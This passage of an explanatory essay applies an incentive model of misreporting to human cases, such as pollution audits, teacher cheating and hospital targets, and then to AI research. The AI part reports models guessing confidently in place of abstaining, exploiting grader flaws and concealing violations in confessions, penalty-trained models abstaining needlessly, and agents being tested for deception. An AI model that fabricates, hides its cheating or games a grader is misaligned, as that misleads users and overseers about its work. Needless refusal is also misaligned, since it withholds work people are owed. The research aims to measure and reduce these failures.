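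Under the old system, an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and that lost business was the reward gap, G. An auditor could also save money by inventing the readings, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while travelling to the plant and analysing samples cost roughly 26,000. The extra sanction, X, was severe in principle, since an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the regulator thought the audits were useless and barely looked at them, so the detection probability, q, was close to zero.

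The new system changed all three quantities. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a favourable report no longer brought in business. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

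Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne dust, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range.

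The repeat measurements did not cluster just below the limit. They therefore rule out two explanations for the cluster in the auditors' reports that involve no misreporting: that factories cleaned up only as much as the law required, or that the regulator chose a limit most plants could just meet. Some of the true readings were far lower than the auditors had reported. In those cases the false figure did not help the factory, but it probably saved the auditor the cost of measuring.

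Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants covered by the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

Because the changes came as a package, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed, but two comparisons that weren't randomized offer some evidence. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money mattered. Under the old system, auditors also seem to have reported more accurately at plants where engineers had recently checked their work, perhaps because the auditors realized that q was higher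 than they had thought.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report. The fall in pollution at the dirtiest plants is consistent with Harford's result for steeply rising penalties.

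### Call centres

Employers can also vary how closely they check reports. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) worked with a company whose employees telephoned people to ask for donations. Employees earned more when they recorded more promises to give, which created the reward gap. The company called back some of the people recorded as promising to give, and deducted pay from the employee if they denied it. In the experiment, the company varied the share of these false reports that it told employees about, which changed how likely employees thought they were to be caught.

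Many employees cheated more when monitoring seemed weaker, but a substantial share did not. Those who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to take advantage of the weaker monitoring. This doesn't prove that better treatment would make them honest, since people who cheat may look for reasons to resent their employer. Some donors may also have changed their minds before the second call, but there is no obvious reason this would happen more often when monitoring seemed weaker.

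*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, another call-centre experiment, varied pay instead, and examined more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 workers. Paying workers based on their performance relative to each other raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage. Cadsby and colleagues had found little lying in their student tournament, but reluctance to harm competitors may not carry over to every workplace.

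Monitoring with mild penalties may fail to improve people's work and still worsen their behaviour in other ways. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and penalized mistakes. Monitoring improved the students' work only when the penalties were harsh, but it made them less punctual under both harsh and mild penalties. About 10 per cent of the students stole coins, and monitoring did not change that share.

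### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

When nobody can repeat the measurement, the reports themselves may contain signs of falsification. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for Chicago teachers and school administrators who had corrected their pupils' answers on multiple-choice tests. They checked each classroom for two signs of cheating, using every answer that pupils gave over several years.

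The first sign of cheating was a large rise in scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year. Pupils keep much of what a good teacher taught them, but they learn nothing when someone corrects their answer sheets. The second sign was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of difficult questions, or getting hard questions right while missing easy ones.

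A suspicious rise and fall in scores or a set of very odd answers can appear by chance, but in honest classrooms the two are largely unrelated. Suppose that scores rise and fall suspiciously in 5 per cent of classrooms with ordinary answers, but in 25 per cent of those with very odd answers. The 20-percentage-point difference is an estimate of how many of the classrooms with very odd answers had cheating. Using this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred on at least one test in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms each year, depending on the cut-offs they used.

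They tested the method by shuffling pupils into imaginary classrooms, where it found no cheating. They also altered real answer sheets to simulate cheating by teachers. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected the cheating only 4 per cent of the time. Correcting six answers for half the class raised that to just under 60 per cent. The method wrongly flagged a good teacher who produced the same improvement honestly 2 per cent of the time.

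If a school district relied on this method alone, q would equal these rates. To deter a risk-neutral teacher, the extra sanction would have to be 24 times the reward gap at a rate of 4 per cent, but only two thirds of the gap at 60 per cent. Teachers in the 1990s presumably faced even less risk of detection, because the method did not exist yet.

In 2002, Chicago's school authorities let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gain on the official test since the previous year, and how scores then changed on the retest. The citywide average gain was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths.

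| Classrooms | Reading gain | Change on retest | Maths gain | Change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers, large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Odd answers, ordinary gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Normal answers, large gains | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Classrooms with large gains and normal answers kept most of their gains, while those with odd answers lost much of theirs. The second row may represent weak teachers who cheated to hide how little their pupils had learned. The authorities used the results to begin disciplinary action against several teachers and other staff.

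Cheating also increased with the stakes. After a change of leadership in 1996, Chicago began holding back pupils who failed the tests and putting schools with low scores on probation. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms, where G had grown most, but not in the others. A general decline in honesty would probably have affected both groups. Cheating was also less common in classrooms where more pupils' scores did not count, and in those where two year groups sat different tests at once, which made answers harder to alter.

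The stakes elsewhere could be higher. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions merit pay of up to $25,000 in California, and states where entire school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results.

Teachers also had ways to raise scores without changing any answer a pupil had given. Earlier studies had found schools spending less time on untested subjects and placing more pupils in special education. Jacob and Levitt also noticed many classrooms in which nearly every pupil's test ended in a long run of the same letter, as if teachers had filled in the blanks. The test had no penalty for wrong answers, so filling in blanks could only raise scores. They left these cases out of their estimate because a teacher could claim to have taught pupils to fill in the blanks themselves.

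### Numbers just inside a target

Statistical evidence of misreporting is weaker when it consists only of a suspicious gap in the numbers. In 2004, after a series of deadly accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other industries, the Chinese government gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category of accident, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures.

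The reward gap here depends on how close a province is to its ceiling. With a ceiling of 200, officials who have recorded 203 deaths can protect their promotions by hiding three. Officials with 150 have no reason to hide any, and those with 300 would have to hide 100, which would be much harder. Little can be learned about q or X from the pattern of reports. For officials, X would be any punishment for hiding deaths beyond the career damage from admitting them.

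Officials could also have kept deaths down near the end of the year by closing dangerous mines. But accidents are partly random, so it is difficult to make the total match the ceiling exactly by improving safety, and much easier to do so by editing the record.

A break at the ceiling doesn't show that the overall fall in deaths was false. According to *Grading Teachers by the Test*, in the New York Times, the government asked for a reduction of 2.5 per cent a year. Meeting that target exactly for eight years would have reduced deaths by only about 18 per cent, but recorded deaths almost halved by 2012. Some of the difference could reflect real safety improvements, and some could be deaths hidden by officials far from a ceiling, which would leave no break in the figures. Fisman and Wang found larger declines where municipal officials also had safety incentives. Safer workplaces could explain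 this, but so could more officials having a reason to hide deaths.

Officials in a province with few deaths might also have had a reason to report extra ones, because a low count could lead to a lower ceiling the next year (the ratchet effect). Fisman and Wang found no sign of such over-reporting.

Company accounts have a similar break at zero. In 1997 David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev found surprisingly few American companies with small losses and surprisingly many with small profits. They estimated that 30 to 44 per cent of companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to show a profit. A manager who avoids reporting a loss may protect the share price and a bonus, which make up G. Auditors check the accounts, but many figures depend on judgements, such as how many customers will fail to pay, so q is low for small adjustments. X can still include dismissal, or prosecution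 for outright fraud.

The accounting researchers Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that the break might come from how researchers scale and select the data. Researchers usually divide earnings by a company's market value, and investors value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones. Some databases also leave out more loss-making companies than profitable ones. Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk replied in 2015 that these problems do not explain the break.

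Even if managers cause the break, they may not be misreporting. In a survey of about 400 finance executives, published in 2005 by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, around 80 per cent said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. The resulting profit is real, although the cuts may harm the company's future. Counting companies on either side of zero therefore can't distinguish false profits from real ones achieved through such cuts. In Gujarat, by contrast, researchers could use repeat measurements to distinguish false reports from real changes in pollution.

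### Records of falsified targets

Official investigations can show how people falsified their reports and what happened to those people afterwards, but they don't reliably show how common falsification is, because investigators mostly look where they already suspect wrongdoing. The table describes the incentives in three well-known cases.

| Case | Reward gap (G) | Detection probability (q) | Extra sanction (X) |
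|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet factories, 1943–62 | Bonuses and political credit for meeting the plan | Low if accountants and local officials cooperated | Often mild, though prison was possible |
| English hospitals, early 2000s | A good public rating and the chief executive's job | Low, with occasional spot checks | Small if missing the target already cost the job |
| US veterans' clinics, to 2014 | Managers' performance ratings and awards | Low until staff complained publicly | Unclear, but too weak to stop the practice |

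Mark Harrison, an economic historian, studied Soviet accounting fraud in *Forging Success* (2011). Managers who fell short of the plan sometimes counted unfinished goods as output or invented output. They often needed accomplices, since a false production figure has to agree with other people's records. An accomplice makes the fraud harder to detect but might also confess. Harrison found that the authorities were often lenient, partly because managers had political protection. The bonus scheme that Weitzman analysed came later and was not designed to prevent managers from inventing output.

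Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the English health service's system of "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The government published ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and chief executives could lose their jobs over poor ratings. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting about 6,000 patients' records. Later spot checks by the Audit Commission, another public auditor, found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts.

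A chief executive who expects to be dismissed for missing a target has little more to lose by lying. A reporter under the +1/−10 scheme is in a similar position when scores cannot fall below −10.

Some English hospitals responded to the targets without making false statements. Some emergency departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when officials measured their waiting times. Others kept patients in ambulances outside so that their measured waiting time started later. Some of the improvement was probably real. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which did not threaten its managers in the same way, and found that long waits fell more in England, but their comparison relied largely on the hospitals' own figures.

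The US Department of Veterans Affairs set its clinics a target of seeing patients within 14 days. It measured the wait from the patient's "desired date", which clerks entered themselves. A clerk could find the first free appointment, enter that day as the date the patient wanted, and record no wait at all. In 2014 the department's inspector general checked a sample of 226 patients at its Phoenix hospital. The hospital had reported that they waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115. About 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment without being on the official list.

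Some false dates may have been mistakes, because the scheduling rules were complicated. But in a national review that year, 13 per cent of schedulers said someone had told them to enter a date other than the one the patient asked for. The reviewers concluded that clinics could not meet the 14-day target with the staff they had. If effort can't make success more likely, a reward for success gives people a reason to lie but no useful reason to work. In the final Phoenix report, the inspector general could not conclude that delays had caused patients' deaths.

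### Making admissions cheaper

A principal can reduce the penalty for admitting a failure instead of punishing lies more heavily. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or licence suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or people found to have broken a rule in the previous five years.

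Here, staying silent counts as a false report of success. Without immunity, a pilot who admits a violation is certain to be suspended, while one who stays silent is suspended only if caught. G is then the harm from the suspension and X is zero, so the pilot does better by staying silent. With immunity, G is little more than the trouble of filling in a form, and the suspension becomes X, the extra sanction for silence. Even a small chance of detection then makes reporting worthwhile.

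By the late 2010s, the scheme was receiving around 100,000 reports a year. That doesn't show how many people would have reported without immunity, since many want to warn others about a danger. Michal Tamuz, who studies how organisations learn from accidents, found better evidence in 1987. Reports rose after the authority introduced computers to detect aircraft flying too close together. The honesty condition predicts this when q rises, although the computers may also have alerted people to errors they would otherwise have missed.

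The number of reports can rise because people break more rules, notice more mistakes or become more willing to admit them, so more reports don't necessarily mean fewer violations. NASA warns users of its database that they can't tell how often a problem occurs from the number of reports about it.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered firms a similar bargain. If a firm finds a violation through its own audits, promptly discloses it and fixes it, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine, but still collects whatever the firm gained by breaking the rule. Suppose a firm saved $50,000 by delaying a new filter, and being caught would cost it that $50,000 plus a $100,000 penalty. Then G is 50,000 and X is 100,000. Disclosure costs $50,000 for certain, so the firm does better to confess only if q is at least one third. A firm that forgot to file a form saved almost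 nothing, so it can confess at almost no cost.

This may explain a 2004 finding by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico. The violations that firms disclosed in exchange for the discount were minor compared with those the agency detected itself, and more often concerned reporting and record-keeping.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the agency had recently inspected them or taken action against them. This supports Kaplow and Shavell's point that a discount works only when there is a real risk of detection. In 2011, Short and Toffel found that facilities that disclosed violations later complied better and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than similar facilities that had not disclosed. But the first group had chosen to disclose, so their managers may already have been planning to improve.

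Price-fixing cartels provide a test of whether disclosure discourages new violations. In 1993 the US Department of Justice guaranteed immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation began. Each firm then had to worry that another would confess first, so the policy raised the probability of being caught as well as reducing the penalty for confessing. Nathan Miller reported in 2009 that the number of cartels discovered rose at first and then fell below its earlier level. This pattern would result if the policy exposed existing cartels and discouraged new ones, but discoveries would also fall if the surviving cartels had become better at hiding.

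## Experiments that change how AI models are scored or trained

An AI model can face rewards and penalties in three places. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and tend to prefer the version that scores best. They also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anyone who uses a model can also describe a reward or penalty in the prompt, but this is only text. Unlike a penalty in training, it doesn't change the model when the user marks an answer wrong.

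### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten influential benchmarks from four public rankings of models. The benchmarks cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, software repair and other skills. Nine give essentially no credit for abstaining.

The exception is WildBench, where another AI model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair response with factual errors or invented details scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" can therefore still score lower than a partly invented answer.

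When a test has no penalty for errors, a model scores best by answering every question. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

One experiment compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about mostly obscure facts. Each model received the questions once with no mention of scoring and once with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

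| Model | Instruction about scoring | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini is given the instruction, it guesses too, and its accuracy becomes the higher of the two. It gives about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones, so roughly one extra guess in eleven is right. With an error penalty above about a tenth of a point, those extra guesses would have lowered its score.

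Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors begin before scoring plays a part, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model can't learn a fact that follows no pattern and hardly ever appears. In their simplified model, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the language model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear many times.

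Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training has fallen short partly because developers choose between models on accuracy, which drops when a model abstains. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by developing models under two kinds of benchmark and comparing the results. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, so they presumably know how at least one developer chooses between models.

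Separate tests of honesty may not change the incentive much if developers care more about the main benchmarks. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that the main tests have to stop rewarding lucky guesses. Some tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, already also measure how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. But a model that got every question wrong and stated zero confidence each time would get a perfect score on that measure.

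### Telling a model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an "open rubric". They tested this in February 2026 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions with no rule stated, and then with rules equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. These set confidence thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90 per cent. (The earlier version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, paired the 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

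They also tried a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and replies that it doesn't know if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows average points per question for penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
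| Gemini 3 Pro, answering twice | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, answering twice | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4, answering twice | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, answering twice | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When no scoring rule was stated, answering twice reduced Gemini's wrong answers from 28 to 9 per cent of questions, but also reduced its right answers from 71 to 61 per cent. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the technique for all four models. When the rule was stated, answering twice improved every score, including accuracy. But when wrong answers carried no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead of withholding one. Some of the improvement therefore came from adapting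 the technique to the rule.

Stating the penalty also helped models that answered only once. GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The models still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A model that judged its chances correctly and followed the rule would never average below zero, because abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues call the failure to abstain overconfidence, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them well and ignored the threshold.

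AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, penalizes wrong answers in its main score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Each right answer adds a point, each wrong answer subtracts one, and abstentions count as zero. Total scores range from −100 to 100. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero.

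Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, scored 13 by answering more questions correctly, about 53 per cent of them. On 88 per cent of the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been 9 points instead of 1, the same answers would have lost more than 3 points per question on average. A single penalty therefore can't rank models for every use, because a model that leads when errors do little harm may be a poor choice when they do serious harm.

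Stated penalties had even less effect on an earlier generation of models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of questions. The prompts said that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, except in a control version that mentioned no penalty. Every version allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

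No model abstained on any of the 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions at any penalty, across about 70,000 answers. When a wrong answer loses 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 99 per cent confident, but the models got between 6 and 36 per cent of the questions wrong. At that penalty, even a model with a 6 per cent error rate would lose about 5 points per question on average.

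The models almost never abstained on school-level maths problems either. The penalty had some effect on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 5 per cent of them with no penalty and 21 per cent at a penalty of 100, and the version of DeepSeek-V3 in the test went from under 2 to 11 per cent. Both models were right to abstain more under the higher penalty, but they still abstained far too little for questions they often got wrong.

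Kalai and colleagues may have seen a stronger response because their models were newer, or because the questions covered obscure facts. A lack of information about a person may be easier for a model to detect than a mistake in its own diagnosis.

### Training with a penalty for errors

The standard reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else, as on a test with no penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, at each of six values of L from 0 to 20.

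Copies of a model, each trained with a different penalty for wrong answers, learned to solve logic puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained and was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. The copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. They abstained on roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the hard ones, so they had learned something about which puzzles they were likely to get wrong.

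The copy trained at a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle, which avoided all errors but made it useless. Always abstaining earns zero, whereas the copy trained at a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even when scored with a penalty of 20. This is probably because a model that gets many puzzles wrong early in training can avoid heavy losses by abstaining, and then never learns to answer well. The copy trained at 10 nearly did the same, abstaining on 97 per cent of easy puzzles about a quarter of the way through training before that figure fell back to 10 per cent.

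No copy scored best at every penalty. The one trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors were not penalized and −2.36 when each error carried a 20-point penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 2,538 competition maths problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
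| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 1 loses about one right answer per 100 problems and avoids five wrong ones. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 loses 19 right answers and avoids two or three wrong ones, so it makes sense only if a wrong answer does nearly eight times as much harm as a right one does good.

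Abstaining on a third of the problems isn't necessarily excessive at a penalty of 10. Going by the table, about three quarters of the extra abstentions replaced answers that the model trained without a penalty got right. But at a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 91 per cent, and answering with a 75 per cent chance would lose 1.75 points on average. In the maths test, the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored best of the five when 10 points were deducted for each error.

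At moderate penalties, the best model's training penalty matched the scoring penalty less closely. When the scoring penalty for an error was 2 points, the model trained with a 1-point penalty narrowly beat the one trained with a 2-point penalty. When the scoring penalty was 5 points, the model trained with a 2-point penalty came first. Mohamadi and colleagues used scores on these same problems to choose which saved version of each model to use, which may also inflate the results slightly.

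Models trained with a penalty were too cautious on some puzzles. On one puzzle, the copy trained without a penalty was right on every attempt, but the copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained 72 per cent of the time. Of 44 explanations for abstaining that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59 per cent mentioned the time or effort involved, and only 14 per cent pointed to a specific contradiction or dead end in the reasoning. The models had a length limit, so running out of room was a real concern, but an "I don't know" could mean either that a puzzle was too hard or that the model had stopped trying.

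Asking several models in turn can recover some of the lost answers. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever the reply was "I don't know". When they left out the model trained without a penalty, the sequence got 88.5 per cent of problems right and 6.9 per cent wrong. That model alone was right equally often, but wrong on 11.4 per cent of problems.

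TruthRL, a method that Wei, Yang and colleagues published in 2025, uses the same three-way reward with the penalty fixed at 1. At that penalty, a model gains on average by answering whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. The researchers trained several Qwen and Llama models and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without documents to consult. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, TruthRL cut invented answers by 28.9 per cent and improved a combined measure of truthfulness by 21.1 per cent.

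A developer could instead fix the error penalty at 1 and vary the score for abstaining. Jha and colleagues did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), with scores from −0.95 to 0.3. A score of −0.5 for "I don't know" lowers the confidence threshold to 25 per cent, and a score of 0.3 raises it to 65 per cent. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that this range is equivalent to error penalties from 0.03 to 1.86 with abstentions scored at zero.

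### Training a model to state its confidence

When a model abstains, the user learns only that its confidence fell below some threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer together with the probability that it is right. Their method, RLCR, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a Brier penalty on the stated probability.

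A proper scoring rule makes it best to state an honest probability for a given answer, but here the model also chooses the answer. It might therefore give an answer it knows to be wrong, state zero confidence, and avoid the penalty entirely. The reward for being right has to outweigh this temptation. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

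p − p(1 − p) = p².

The average score rises with the chance that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right scores 0.49 on average and one with a 40 per cent chance scores 0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but putting it in place of the Brier penalty breaks this result. The expected reward for an honestly stated p becomes

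p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For an answer with an even chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. With natural logarithms, this is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. At 70 per cent, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.09, so it is the better choice.

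The problem is that a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that any proper score with limited penalties can work if the reward for a right answer is large enough. For instance, if stated probabilities had to stay between 0.001 and 0.999, a reward of 7 for each right answer would be enough. They also warn that methods that reward only accurate confidence, and not right answers, leave the same incentive in place.

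Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They trained a comparison model in the same way but rewarded it only for right answers.

| Model | Right answers | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Right answers on other tests | Gap on other tests |
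|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The gap is the average difference between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. Rewarding honest confidence (RLCR) reduced it from 37 percentage points to 3 with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, ordinary training made the gap worse than before training, and RLCR roughly halved it to 21 points, which is still large. On some of these questions, the model gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

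Damani and colleagues found that rewarding a model for honesty worked much better than asking it to be honest. When they told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model, which was rewarded for honesty, had a gap of 0.09 even without that analysis.

RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, so the model still answers every question, and 38 per cent of its answers on the main test were wrong. Users have to set their own threshold and ignore any answer with a stated confidence below it.

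Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on their maths problems, with their own RLCR version of Qwen3.5-4B. At a penalty of 1, the RLCR model did about as well as the model trained to abstain. At a penalty of 10, filtering out every answer below 91 per cent confidence discarded 55 per cent of the answers and left 43 per cent right and 3 per cent wrong. The model trained to abstain at that penalty got 63 per cent right and made about as many errors. Thresholds of 67 and 83 per cent gave almost identical results for the RLCR model, which suggests that it rarely stated a confidence between the two.

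### Rewarding an honest account separately from the task

If a grader rewards apparent success, a model lowers its own reward by admitting that it skipped a test, used a forbidden shortcut or guessed at a figure. In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025, the model answers and is then asked for a "confession", an account of how well it followed its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't change the reward for the original answer.

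This removes the reward gap for the confession. A model that cheated keeps whatever it earned by cheating whether or not it admits it, so it gains nothing by lying in its confession and loses reward if the grader catches the lie. In principle, any chance of detection is enough to make honesty the better choice. The amnesty for pilots who report their own mistakes also protects people who confess, but a pilot who knows about the amnesty may still try to avoid mistakes, while a model that keeps the full reward for a successful cheat has no reason to stop cheating.

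OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations that tempted it to invent facts, ignore instructions or exploit flaws in the grading. The model often confessed when its main answer had hidden something, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases.

That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, 4.4 per cent would mean that it concealed about 22 per cent of its violations. A confession can also cover only what the model detects. If the model treats an invented fact as true, even a sincere confession will omit the error.

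The arrangement depends on keeping the reward for confessing separate from the reward for the answer. A developer who finds a confession of cheating will want to stop rewarding the cheating. But if they lower the reward for that answer, confessing again leads to a loss of reward, and further training may teach the model to keep quiet. Developers can instead use confessions to find flaws in a grader and fix it for all future answers, not just those that came with a confession. This still gives any reporter who looks far enough ahead less reason to confess.

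### Threats and rewards in an agent's instructions

Prompts for AI agents rarely include a table of points and are more likely to mention a deadline, an impatient client or a ranking. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,532 pairs of tasks to measure how such details affect deception. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one contains only routine instructions and the other adds one of four inducements.

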